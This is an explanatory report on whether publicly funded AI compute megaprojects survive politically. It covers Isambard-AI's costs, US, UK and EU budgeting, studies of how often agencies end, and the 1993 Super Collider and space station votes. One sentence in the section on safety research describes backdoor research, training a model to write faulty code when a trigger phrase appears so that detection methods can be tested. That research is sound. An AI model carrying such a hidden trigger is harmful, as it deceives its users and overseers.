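# Political durability of publicly funded compute megaprojects and their value for safety research

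## What public AI compute is and how governments pay for it

Compute is computing capacity for training, running or studying artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is usually measured in AI chips or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Public compute is compute that a government pays for and whose use it can at least partly direct. This includes a supercomputer at a state-funded university and vouchers that researchers spend with a commercial cloud provider. It excludes a tax break for a company's own data centre, since the government gets no say over who uses the chips. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveys public compute schemes in several countries. It uses a looser definition, which requires only that government funding give some group access to compute.

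Governments have bought supercomputers for decades, largely for physics, weather forecasting and nuclear weapons work. Some of the AI projects of the 2020s are megaprojects, meaning a single facility or programme that costs roughly a billion dollars or more and takes years to build. Some AI safety researchers hope these projects will let them work outside the AI companies. For that to happen, the projects must outlast the governments that start them and keep allocating chips to safety work after the initial enthusiasm fades.

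### Inside an AI supercomputer

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a convenient example because its builders documented it in *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024). The machine has 5,448 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic in AI models. To train a large model, engineers split the work across hundreds or thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the machine needs a very fast internal network and storage that can supply data at the same pace. Each GPU draws more than 500 watts and gives it off as heat, which liquid piped to the chips carries away. The machine is housed in prefabricated modules in a car park on the edge of the city.

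Electric power limited the machine's size. The university first proposed 3,000 GPUs. The government then asked for the largest machine that the site's 5-megawatt supply could support, and the suppliers fitted 5,448. Finally, public compute needs staff to keep the software current and help people use it. Many of Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that researchers often lack the skills to use such machines unaided.

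The chips, network, building and power connection are one-off costs. Electricity, staff and maintenance come back every year. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the one-off part at over £200 million and the total at over £300 million across five or six years of service. That leaves something like £100 million for running the machine, or £17–20 million a year, most of it for electricity and then for staff. (These were plans from 2024, before the full machine existed.)

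Calling the chips a "one-off" cost is slightly misleading, because they age and have to be replaced, and a government that budgets only for electricity leaves out the larger expense. Building a commercial data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In a separate model, Epoch AI spread the purchase costs of a one-gigawatt centre over the working life of the equipment, added the running costs, and got about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of that, based on the model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers drawing 71% of their rated power, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads). The lifespan of the hardware makes a far bigger difference, with the yearly total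 at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Why people outside the companies want it

Companies own most large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on about 500 systems and reports that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The data cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a count of chip ownership shows a similar trend. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

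University researchers have far less compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These researchers can do plenty of useful work on small models but cannot train or retrain large ones, so they ask companies for credits, join a company, or study something else. As a result, according to Davies and Vipra, talent moves to industry, independent assessment of AI systems gets weaker, and subjects with little commercial appeal, including AI safety, may not get enough resources.

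Safety research and evaluation need different resources. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to understand and limit their dangers. For example, a team might take an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), train it to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears, and then test ways to detect or remove that behaviour. The team needs the model's parameters and enough chips to retrain it many times, and public compute can supply the chips. Evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. For example, a tester might give a finished model fifty break-in tasks on an isolated practice network and count how many it completes. The tester needs access to the particular model that people are worried about. If that model is closed, it is kept on a company's servers, and the tester needs the company's agreement to use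 it, however much public hardware is available.

Chips may not be the main shortage. Scientific papers with industry co-authors are more likely to extend AI models, and *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) reports that the link holds even after accounting for funding and compute. Industry researchers may bring practical know-how or, as the paper notes, may be choosing such projects in the first place. The paper also warns that if a public programme subsidises access to a company's model, more people take part but all of them depend on the company, a problem that seems harder to answer.

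The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million from the private sector, according to Davies and Vipra. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, includes work on the "interpretability, security and trust" of AI among its four goals. The contributions it lists include up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. These credits are useful, but they come from a company whose models safety researchers would want to examine.

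### The main projects

NAIRR gives US researchers and teachers access to compute, data and models, and it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The US Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It links supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets into one platform, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. The Next National Supercomputer in Edinburgh is a separate machine for UK science. Its building had a complete frame by September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) from EPCC, the university centre that will run the machine. The European Union's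 AI gigafactories are very large AI data centres that private consortia are to build, with the EU and member states committing to buy computing time.

These differ greatly in size. On the figures above, NAIRR is too small to be a megaproject. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run it permanently, less than a fifth of the cost of Isambard-AI. AIRR began with £250 million for its first two machines, and the British government has since pledged over £1 billion to expand it (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Isambard-AI is still small by commercial standards. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected the most powerful data centre of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 250 times as many as Isambard-AI, whose GPUs use the same H100 design.

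### One year, several years, seven years

In the United States, the federal government can spend money only under an act of Congress, and Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may suggest a sum. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, normally one year at a time. Saturno and Lynch (2023), in the Congressional Research Service guide *The Appropriations Process*, stress that Congress has no duty to fund what it has authorized. The rules of both chambers treat any sum named in an authorization as an upper limit on the appropriation. Congress can also keep funding a programme whose authorization has expired. So when Congress is reported to have "created" a billion-dollar computing programme, it may not yet have provided any money for it.

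The fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations acts by then. Between fiscal 1977 and 2023 it did so four times, most recently for fiscal 1997. In the other years it has typically passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, usually at the previous year's rate. If Congress fails to pass even that, the affected agencies have to stop most of their work. Most continuing resolutions forbid agencies to start new programmes unless Congress writes in an exception, called an "anomaly". This favours existing programmes. A working supercomputer can keep running for some months at the previous year's funding rate, but a planned one cannot start without an exception, and one under construction may be held to that rate when payment for its chips is due.

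The yearly cycle also affects what a programme is for. Appropriations acts tend to give an agency a lump sum per account, and the committees explain in accompanying reports how they want the agency to spend it. These reports are not usually legally binding, but agencies tend to follow them. A committee can request computing time for safety research in one year's report and leave it out of the next, without any change in the total appropriation. Congress can reduce the effect of the yearly cycle by granting money that stays available for several years or until the agency has spent it.

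Britain plans further ahead, with the Treasury, its finance ministry, setting every department's budget for several years at once in a spending review. The review separates day-to-day spending, such as salaries, from capital spending, such as buildings and equipment. The Starmer government, in office from 2024 to 2026, committed to three-year budgets for day-to-day spending and five-year budgets for capital, with a new review every two years, according to the UK government's *What is a Spending Review?*. Each review comes before the previous budgets run out, so ministers can revise the later years before they begin, which makes a five-year capital budget much less certain than its length suggests.

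The planned £750 million AIRR machine shows where the gaps are. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invited universities and other research organisations to offer a site for it in July 2026. By the account in DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the money covers the build: £400 million for novel and specialised chips, and £350 million for conventional hardware and the data centre. On running costs DSIT says only that it may add more. The first part should open in early 2028 and the whole machine in the financial year 2029–30. But HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets day-to-day budgets only to 2028–29 and capital budgets to 2029–30. To the extent that electricity and staff count as day-to-day spending, nobody has yet budgeted for the complete machine's first year, and on either count the budgets end about when its working life begins. (The responsible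 ministry may not last that long either. By November 2026 a different department, for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, was publishing AIRR's first official evaluation.)

The European Union budgets furthest ahead. Its governments agree a budget framework for seven years at a time, unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent, and the present one runs from 2021 to 2027. Once a programme is in the framework, opponents have few chances to remove it. For supercomputers, however, the EU covers only part of the cost. Davies and Vipra report that the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) splits its funding equally between the EU and member states. It divides the computing time similarly, with half going to researchers from across the EU and the rest to member states to allocate. A national government that pays half the cost can therefore show a benefit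 at home, which gives it a reason to keep paying. But the seven-year framework does not protect its contribution from its own parliament or budget troubles.

Isambard-AI's designers expected it to run for five or six years. Of the periods above, only the EU's, at seven years, is longer, and it would cover that whole lifespan only if a machine opened early in the period.

### Survival, cancellation and capture

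Cancellation means that the government stops paying before the machine is finished or wears out. Survival means that the funding continues. Capture is survival on terms that serve a narrow group, such as contractors, a region or large customers, at the expense of the programme's stated purpose. Political durability is a programme's ability to keep both its funding and its purpose through changes of budget, government and public mood, so a captured programme has survived but is not durable.

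Suppose a government opens a national AI machine for university research and safety testing. Ten years later it is on its third set of chips, and no finance minister has ever tried to close it. But two companies use most of its time to train commercial products, the supplier's contract has become too awkward to reopen, and safety researchers wait months for a few hours on the machine. Judged by its budget alone, the project is a success. Davies and Vipra worry about a very similar outcome, which they call "value capture", where large technology companies train models on public systems and keep the value for themselves. They see purchasing as a second route to value capture, because few firms sell AI chips and a public programme therefore sends money to companies that already dominate the market, whoever uses the machine.

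Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the top tier of US research universities made up about 71% of the users of the national academic computing systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This imbalance does not prove capture, because most of the people with large computing problems may simply work at those universities. A programme can also miss its purpose without being captured by a narrow group. ARCHER2, Britain's national academic supercomputer, has no GPUs, and some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed now think that was the wrong choice because it leaves the machine poorly suited to AI research.

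These cases differ in allocation, the process that decides who gets computing time on a shared machine and how much. For the new AIRR system, DSIT intends to make that decision itself rather than leave it to the host. This would prevent a university from quietly selling the time to its industrial partners, but a later minister could also move the time from safety research to something else without changing the budget.

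## How often public programmes are ended or remade

Public AI machines are too new to have much of a track record. The closest evidence comes from ordinary government agencies and programmes, mostly American, which political scientists have been counting since the 1970s. Their estimates of the share that end range from about 6% to about 60%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### The myth of the immortal agency

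Herbert Kaufman made the first count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), comparing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973. Of 421 agencies, only 27 had disappeared. Later writers cited this as proof that agencies almost never end.

Of the agencies that existed in 1923, 15% had disappeared by 1973, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). The 27 deaths should not be divided by all 421 agencies, because the 421 include agencies that began after 1923 and still existed in 1973, which could not have counted as deaths. Even 15% is probably too low as a guide to the fate of a new agency. Glor (2013) points out in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* that two snapshots taken 50 years apart miss every agency that began and ended in between. Kaufman admitted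 that the selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided it by listing the agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 and following each one from its first year. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. (That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The paper itself prints 62%, apparently a slip.)

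Lewis also used a looser definition of death. Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only if it and all its parts disappeared. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it disappeared along with all its functions, but also if its name, location and functions all changed while its staff and some of its work carried on. A change of name alone did not count. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they ended two science agencies in the Interior Department. They closed the Bureau of Mines within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. When they ended the National Biological Service, most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, but Lewis still included the service among the 251 deaths.

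### Which agencies end, and when

Lewis used a hazard model to find out what puts agencies at risk. The hazard is the chance that an agency that has survived so far will end in the coming year. The model estimates how much a given circumstance multiplies this chance, using every year of every agency's life, including agencies that were still running when the data stopped.

An agency's hazard of being ended was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as under divided government, which the United States will have again from January 2027. Lewis estimates that the hazard more than tripled for an agency that began under one party's full control and now faced the other's. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely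 to end as those that a president or department created by executive action, since a president can undo an executive order without Congress.

Public programmes can be ended by the party that created them as well as by its opponents. Boin and colleagues followed 63 federal bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936, and found that 16 still existed in 2007. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, so they never faced a Republican president or Congress. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended. Some of these were Depression relief agencies, which lasted eight years on average. A programme started in a crisis can lose its supporters once the crisis passes or a bigger one arrives.

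*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposes that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises, and later falls. Several theorists had argued that the risk is highest at birth and falls every year as the agency gathers clients and allies. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician who has set up an agency cannot directly see how good it is and learns about it from occasional failures, such as a scandal or an accident. Closing the agency costs money and is hard to undo, so the politician waits until the failures outweigh the cost of closing it plus the value of waiting to learn more. The risk is low at first because a new agency has had little time to fail, and it eventually falls because many of the agencies still standing rarely fail.

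Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned-up version of the same data, without agencies that Congress had meant to be temporary. Of 398 agencies, 227 had ended. The risk that a surviving agency would end did start low, rise with age and then fall unevenly. The age at which the risk peaked is less certain, because it is about five years in the raw curve but 12 in the paper's conclusion.

They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high. Closing an agency means paying for severance, buying off its supporters and often setting up a replacement, although people usually defend closures as a way to save money. This finding is less certain than the one about timing because it weakens once the model allows for the number of new agencies in each year. The largest deficit in the data was also about $310 billion in 1995 dollars, well below recent ones. The finding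 covers only closure. An agency may survive a decade of tight budgets with half its funding, which for a computing programme could mean no new machine.

In Carpenter and Lewis's data, 227 agencies ended over about 6,300 agency-years, or 3.6% a year. Glor gives a rate of only 1.12% by dividing the 57% of agencies that died by the study's 51 years. That treats every agency as if it had existed throughout, but half were in the data for 12 years or less. The American rate may be unusually high. Glor's review includes a study of German federal agencies in which only 22 of the 140 that began between 1949 and 2006 died, although definitions of death vary between countries.

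### Programmes last longer than agencies

An agency can disappear while its programmes continue elsewhere, and a researcher who depends on a computing grant cares more about the programme. The main study of programmes is *After Enactment* (2010), by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. They followed all 2,059 federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, of which 197 ended. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a programme had about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and a 4–5% chance of either ending or "mutating", meaning that Congress restructured it. After about a decade the risk fell. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that about 15% of programmes end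 within 20 years. Only 10% of the programmes in *After Enactment* ended because many were still young when the data stopped.

These yearly risks look small, but they compound. If a programme faces the same risk *h* every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Taking 4.5% as the middle of the range for death or restructuring gives:

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
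|---|---|---|
| 1% (death) | 90% | 82% |
| 4.5% (death or restructuring) | 63% | 40% |

The 20-year column is too pessimistic because it applies the first decade's yearly risk to the second. At a constant 1% a year, 18% of programmes would end within 20 years, but Patashnik reports 15%. An increase from 10% ended after ten years to 15% after twenty implies a yearly risk of about 0.6% in the second decade. The share of programmes that last 20 years without being ended or restructured is therefore probably above 40%, but the published summaries do not give the second-decade rate needed to calculate it.

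Hazard studies often also report a *cumulative* hazard, which is the sum of the yearly risks. At 4.5% a year, it reaches about 1 after 22 years. A cumulative hazard is not a probability and can go above 1. Each year's risk applies only to programmes that are still untouched, so a cumulative hazard of 1 leaves 1/*e* of them, or about 37%, unchanged. The University of Chicago describes the rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations as "remarkably high". That seems fair for restructuring but much less so for elimination, since nine in ten programmes survive their first decade.

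Elections also affect whether programmes survive. Terminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration and again in the 1990s under a new conservative majority. A programme is more likely to end the wider the ideological gap between the Congress that passed it and the current one. When the majority that enacted a programme later loses 10% of its seats, the growth rate of the programme's spending drops by about 4%. (According to the university's summary, spending itself falls by 4%, which would be a much harsher cut.) Drawing on Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse*, Patashnik adds that a law passed on one party's votes is more exposed to repeal than a law passed with the same number of votes from both parties. The book also finds that a law's risk of repeal rises for about a decade after it is signed.

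The studies of agencies, programmes and laws therefore disagree about when the risk peaks, although all of them find it lower later on. There are two explanations for this decline. Howell's is that, over ten years, interest groups and a bureaucracy grow up around a programme and protect it. The other is that fragile programmes tend to go first, which lowers the average risk even if no individual programme becomes safer. Suppose half of all new programmes face a yearly risk of 8% and half face 1%, and that these risks never change. The average starts at 4.5%, but after ten years most of the fragile programmes have gone and the average among the rest is 3.3%.

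If the risk of termination falls with age because programmes gain protectors, then supporters of public compute should concentrate on getting it through the first ten years. If it falls because weaker programmes are ended early, then reaching ten years gives no protection in itself, and how the programme began matters more. Both explanations are probably partly right. Patashnik describes durable programmes as those that build a coalition with a stake in them and lead firms or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, which takes time. But Boin and colleagues found that the initial design of the New Deal bodies also affected how long they lasted, and that these effects changed as the bodies aged.

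### How far this applies to a supercomputer

Few entries in any of these datasets resemble a national AI machine. The dataset of 2,059 programmes excludes defence, procurement and single construction projects. Lewis left out research institutions, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The programmes in the data are fairly similar to NAIRR, which gives researchers computing time and credits, but not to a £750 million machine on one site.

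Size could protect a compute megaproject. Patashnik thinks larger programmes tend to outlast "really tiny ones", other things being equal, and a big project has suppliers, users and a host region that will complain if it closes. But Lewis found that neither a separate line in the federal budget nor a larger starting budget had a statistically significant effect on an agency's risk of termination.

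A megaproject also has weaknesses that a typical grant programme lacks. It spends heavily for years before it has any users to defend it. Patashnik blames a similar delay for some of the early trouble of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, whose costs were visible at once while some of its main benefits arrived three or four years later. A megaproject is also a more obvious target for cuts, because cancelling it frees far more money than cancelling a small grant scheme. If its funding is cut midway, the half-built machine is of little use, whereas a grant programme that loses half its money can still make half its grants.

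A machine like Isambard-AI has a planned life of five or six years, so it comes up for replacement while the programme is still in its risky first decade. It is unclear whether the first machine's supporters would also back a second, or whether the programme would have to build support from scratch. If it had to start again each time, a public compute programme might never reach the safer years that follow.

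### Survival under new terms

For people who rely on a programme's purpose, restructuring can be as bad as termination, and it is more common. Glor summarises a study by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood of 2,245 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. An organisation ended outright in 14% of these changes and was succeeded by another in 49%. Restructuring is also more common among programmes. Their yearly risk of being ended is 1%, and their yearly risk of being either ended or restructured is 4–5%, so Congress remakes three or four programmes for each one it ends.

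Abolishing an agency sometimes strengthens the work it was set up to do. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, used federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to see what happened to the staff of agencies that Congress had abolished for failing at their job. Most kept working for the government at much the same pay. The Commodity Exchange Authority, a small office in the Department of Agriculture that regulated futures markets, drew heavy criticism in the early 1970s. In 1974 Congress replaced it with a more powerful commission and moved the staff there.

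The Renegotiation Board recovered excess profits from defence contractors. Between 1951 and 1977 it returned about a billion dollars at a cost of about $100 million. By the 1970s it was mostly pursuing small contractors and clearing large ones after limited analysis. Then a more determined chairman took over and recoveries rose. Industry lobbyists were already campaigning against the Board. Its authorization lapsed in 1976, and its money ran out in March 1979. Opponents in Congress argued that it was obsolete because thousands of auditors now checked defence contracts in advance. Some observers at the time thought it closed because it had started to work. Libgober finds this plausible and suggests that a weak Board had suited its political surroundings better. A public body that tests powerful companies' AI models could face the same pressure to go easy on them in order to survive.

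The 4–5% figure is an imperfect guide to this kind of loss. It includes some restructurings that leave users no worse off, as when a programme moves to a new department and keeps its budget and rules. It also probably misses other losses. If a minister moved safety researchers' chip-hours to other work, someone counting terminations and restructurings would most likely record that the programme had survived the year.

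## Why Congress cancelled the Super Collider and kept the space station

Statistics on hundreds of agencies and programmes give the odds of survival, but they cannot explain why one large project survives and another is cancelled. Comparing two projects that came before the same politicians in the same week helps explain the difference. On 23 June 1993 the US House of Representatives voted 216–215 to keep NASA's planned space station. The next day it voted 280–150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Both projects were billions of dollars over their first estimates, and neither had yet produced any scientific results.

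### How the collider lost the House

The collider would have driven two beams of protons in opposite directions around an 87-kilometre tunnel and smashed them together. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had seen. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. The Department of Energy then held a site competition and received proposals for 43 locations in 25 states, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). In November 1988 it chose Waxahachie, a small town south of Dallas. Texas had offered to contribute $1 billion.

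Critics often say the collider began losing support when the department chose Texas. Jeffreys (1992), in *Super Boondoggle*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes a report that support was nearly unanimous until then. Losing the competition may have weakened some members' support, but in June 1989, seven months after the choice, the House still voted 331–92 to go ahead with construction, according to the physicist and historian Michael Riordan (2016). Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108* gives the count as 330–93.

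The price rose sharply after that. The department had told Congress in 1987 that the collider would cost $5.3 billion. It raised the figure to $8.25 billion in January 1991, and in May 1993 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated more than $11 billion. Rezendes (1993) explained the last increase to a House subcommittee in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. The department had left out about $1.2 billion, mostly for the particle detectors and for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring opened. President Clinton's plan to spread construction over three more years added at least $1.6 billion.

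Slower spending raises a project's total cost because salaries and overheads continue for longer while prices rise. The collider's laboratory calculated that a federal cap of $650 million a year would add 18 months and $570 million. At $550 million a year the collider could not be finished, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. Clinton's plan provided $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more in each of the next two years, before a jump to $812 million in 1998. This plan to reduce annual spending helped raise the estimated total to $11 billion, which opponents could cite a month before the vote.

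The House first voted to end the collider in June 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate saved it. In 1993 the Senate backed it again, and negotiators from the two chambers put its full funding into the final energy bill. The House rejected the deal on 19 October by 282 to 143, and Congress then ended the project. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, and workers had dug about a quarter of the tunnel. In *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*, from April 1992, GAO had expected funding to become more secure as spending mounted.

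### The station's escape

Reagan announced the station in 1984 at a cost of $8 billion. By 1993 NASA's estimate was $31.3 billion through 2000, while GAO's *Space Station* (1993) put the cost at $43 billion, plus at least $78 billion more through 2027. The estimates use different price levels and cover different things, so the true increase is hard to work out. In February 1993 Clinton ordered NASA to cut the next five years' cost from $14.4 billion to at most $9 billion. NASA's cheapest design exceeded that limit, but Clinton went ahead with a scaled-down station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993).

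The space station's one-vote win on 23 June was on an authorization bill, according to *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The station won the funding vote five days later by 220 to 196. Because Congress can fund a programme without a current authorization, losing the first vote would have been a serious blow to the station but would not necessarily have ended it.

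The table puts that week in context with other votes on the two projects, taken from AIP's bulletins and Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC*. Votes to keep a project come first, with the share in favour in brackets.

| Vote | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| House, 1992 | 181–232 (44%) | 237–181 (57%) |
| Senate, 1992 | 62–32 (66%) | 63–34 (65%) |
| House, June 1993 | 150–280 (35%) | 216–215 (50%), then 220–196 on the money (53%) |
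| Senate, September 1993 | 57–42 (58%) | 59–40 (60%) |

Senators supported the two projects almost equally. In the House, support for both fell between 1992 and 1993, by nine percentage points for the collider and four to seven for the station, but the collider was already 13 points behind the station in 1992. A good explanation has to account for that 1992 gap and for its absence in the Senate.

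The June vote on the station also affected the vote on the collider the next day. Congressional aides told the Los Angeles Times that the unexpectedly close station vote made the collider's defeat much more likely. Physics Today reported that Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate who lobbied for the collider, thought many members "needed a symbolic act of budget cutting". If one large cut was enough for them, sparing the station left the collider as the obvious candidate.

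### Explanations that fit both projects

The collider and the station faced the same budget caps and the same newly elected members, so the deficit, the most popular explanation, does not by itself explain why Congress cancelled only the collider. A 1990 law capped the part of the budget that includes research, so extra money for one project had to come from another. After the 1992 election more than a quarter of the House was new, and many of the newcomers had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 newcomers who voted on the collider in October 1993, 81 voted against it, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). Longer-serving members also voted against it, by 200 to 111, so it would have lost even without the newcomers' votes.

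Both projects were also poorly managed. The collider's contractor produced its first monthly cost report in December 1992, four years after the site was chosen, and GAO found the reports still inaccurate the following June. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary later dismissed the contractor. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, said in the debate that his support for the station depended on immediate changes in how NASA ran it, as AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993) records. But the station's supporters had a new design and a reform plan to vote for. Riordan thinks the collider already had a reputation in Congress for being out of control by the time its cost controls began to work.

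Kevles, a historian of science, attributes the collider's cancellation mainly to the end of the Cold War. After 1945 Congress paid for physics largely on trust, because physicists had built the atomic bomb and might one day produce something equally important. Accelerators were a kind of insurance against the Soviet Union producing it first. By 1993 that argument had lost its force. That May, at Senator John Warner's request, GAO reported that the collider had no direct bearing on national security. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding it if the country still faced a rival like the Soviet Union.

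However, Warner had also asked GAO about the station. According to GAO's *Space Station* (1993) (not the report on cost growth, which has the same main title), the Pentagon had no real need for the station either. So the loss of a military purpose better explains why both projects were in danger than why Congress cancelled only one.

Kevles's fuller version of the argument better explains the station's survival. He argues that Congress will tolerate high costs for a great national purpose, especially when local interests reinforce it, and that the collider failed on both counts. The station's supporters could argue that ending it would end American human spaceflight, and that it employed engineers whom the defence industry no longer needed. In 1994 the House kept the station by 278 to 155. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) attributes the result partly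 to an agreement to cooperate with Russia, which gave the station a new foreign-policy purpose. That agreement came too late to explain the votes of June 1993.

The problems the two projects shared still mattered. If both had kept to their budgets, probably neither would have come so close to cancellation. But those problems cannot explain why the House kept the station and not the collider.

### Jobs, partners and phone calls

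Handberg (2001), in *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs*, compares the two projects and argues that NASA saved the station by spreading contracts across the country, while members of Congress saw the collider as a Texas project. The station employed more than 4,000 people in California alone. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that David Obey, a Democrat who wanted to end the station, called it "a flying pork machine" and said NASA had put contracts in most congressional districts.

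The collider's laboratory tried to do the same. It boasted of 20,000 orders in 46 states, worth nearly $800 million, or about $40,000 an order. Most of the procurement money went to five states, and Texas received far more than any other. The project had also given more than $100 million in research money to 90 universities and institutes in about 30 states. Spreading small sums across many places seems to have won the project few votes.

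The jobs theory has some statistical support. In *NASA Funding in Congress*, Machay and Steinberg (2020) analysed five contested House votes on space bills between 1991 and 2015. They conclude that benefits to a member's constituents can matter when a bill lacks broad support from both parties. But none of these was a 1993 station vote, and the paper also cites earlier research showing that party loyalty mattered. A dozen Republicans who had backed the station under President George H. W. Bush opposed it under Clinton, while 13 Democrats switched the other way.

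Many members also voted against local jobs. Eighteen of California's 52 representatives opposed the station in the one-vote contest, including Anthony Beilenson, who had many station workers as constituents. Charles Schumer of New York told the House that the station's 153 jobs in his state cost $126,666 each and were a good reason to oppose it. The Senate offers stronger evidence against the idea that the spread of jobs was decisive, because senators should then have preferred the station too, and they barely did. This may be partly because J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who had opposed the collider until General Dynamics planned a magnet factory in his state, chaired both Senate panels responsible for it.

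The White House also worked much harder for the station. NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls to wavering members in the 36 hours before the first vote, and Vice President Al Gore lobbied on the House floor. Clinton and O'Leary sent letters supporting the collider but made no calls, according to Physics Today. Texas had also lost influence, because within a few years Bush had left the White House and two powerful Texans, House Speaker Jim Wright and Senate finance chairman Lloyd Bentsen, had left Congress. A day of phone calls could easily have decided the station's one-vote win but could hardly have closed the collider's 130-vote gap.

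Another real difference is that the station had foreign partners, which had formally joined in 1988. A reviewer in CERN Courier's *Tunnel visions* (2016) thinks it survived "most probably" because it was international from the beginning, but gives no evidence from the votes. The collider needed $1.7 billion from abroad and had received about $15 million by December 1992. Reagan's officials had sold it as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which made it awkward to ask other countries to pay. Congress wanted foreign money without giving up jobs or technology in return. In early 1993 O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan for $1 billion. Riordan found memos in which White House staff advised against sending it, partly because it might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia.

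Physicists were divided over the collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics who testified against it, said high-energy physicists received about ten times as much federal money per head as those in other fields. Supporters claimed accelerator research had made magnetic resonance imaging possible, but a pioneer of the technique told Congress this was wrong. Sherwood Boehlert, who led the House campaign to end the collider, said he became an opponent after the president of the American Physical Society told him its value was "highly overrated".

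Yet scientific quality seems to have done little to protect either project. Even Boehlert called the collider "good science" while objecting to its price. The station survived even though its critics said that repeated redesigns had ruined its scientific mission.

### Would a smaller machine have survived?

Riordan argues that the collider was too large and expensive for one country to build alone. He thinks a project costing less than $1 billion at Fermilab, the national accelerator laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson. Fermilab proposed a similar project in 1983. It already had the buildings and a team of experienced accelerator builders, who could have turned to other work whenever Congress provided less money than expected. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that building in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. Building there also meant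 hiring engineers from the defence industry, who clashed with the physicists.

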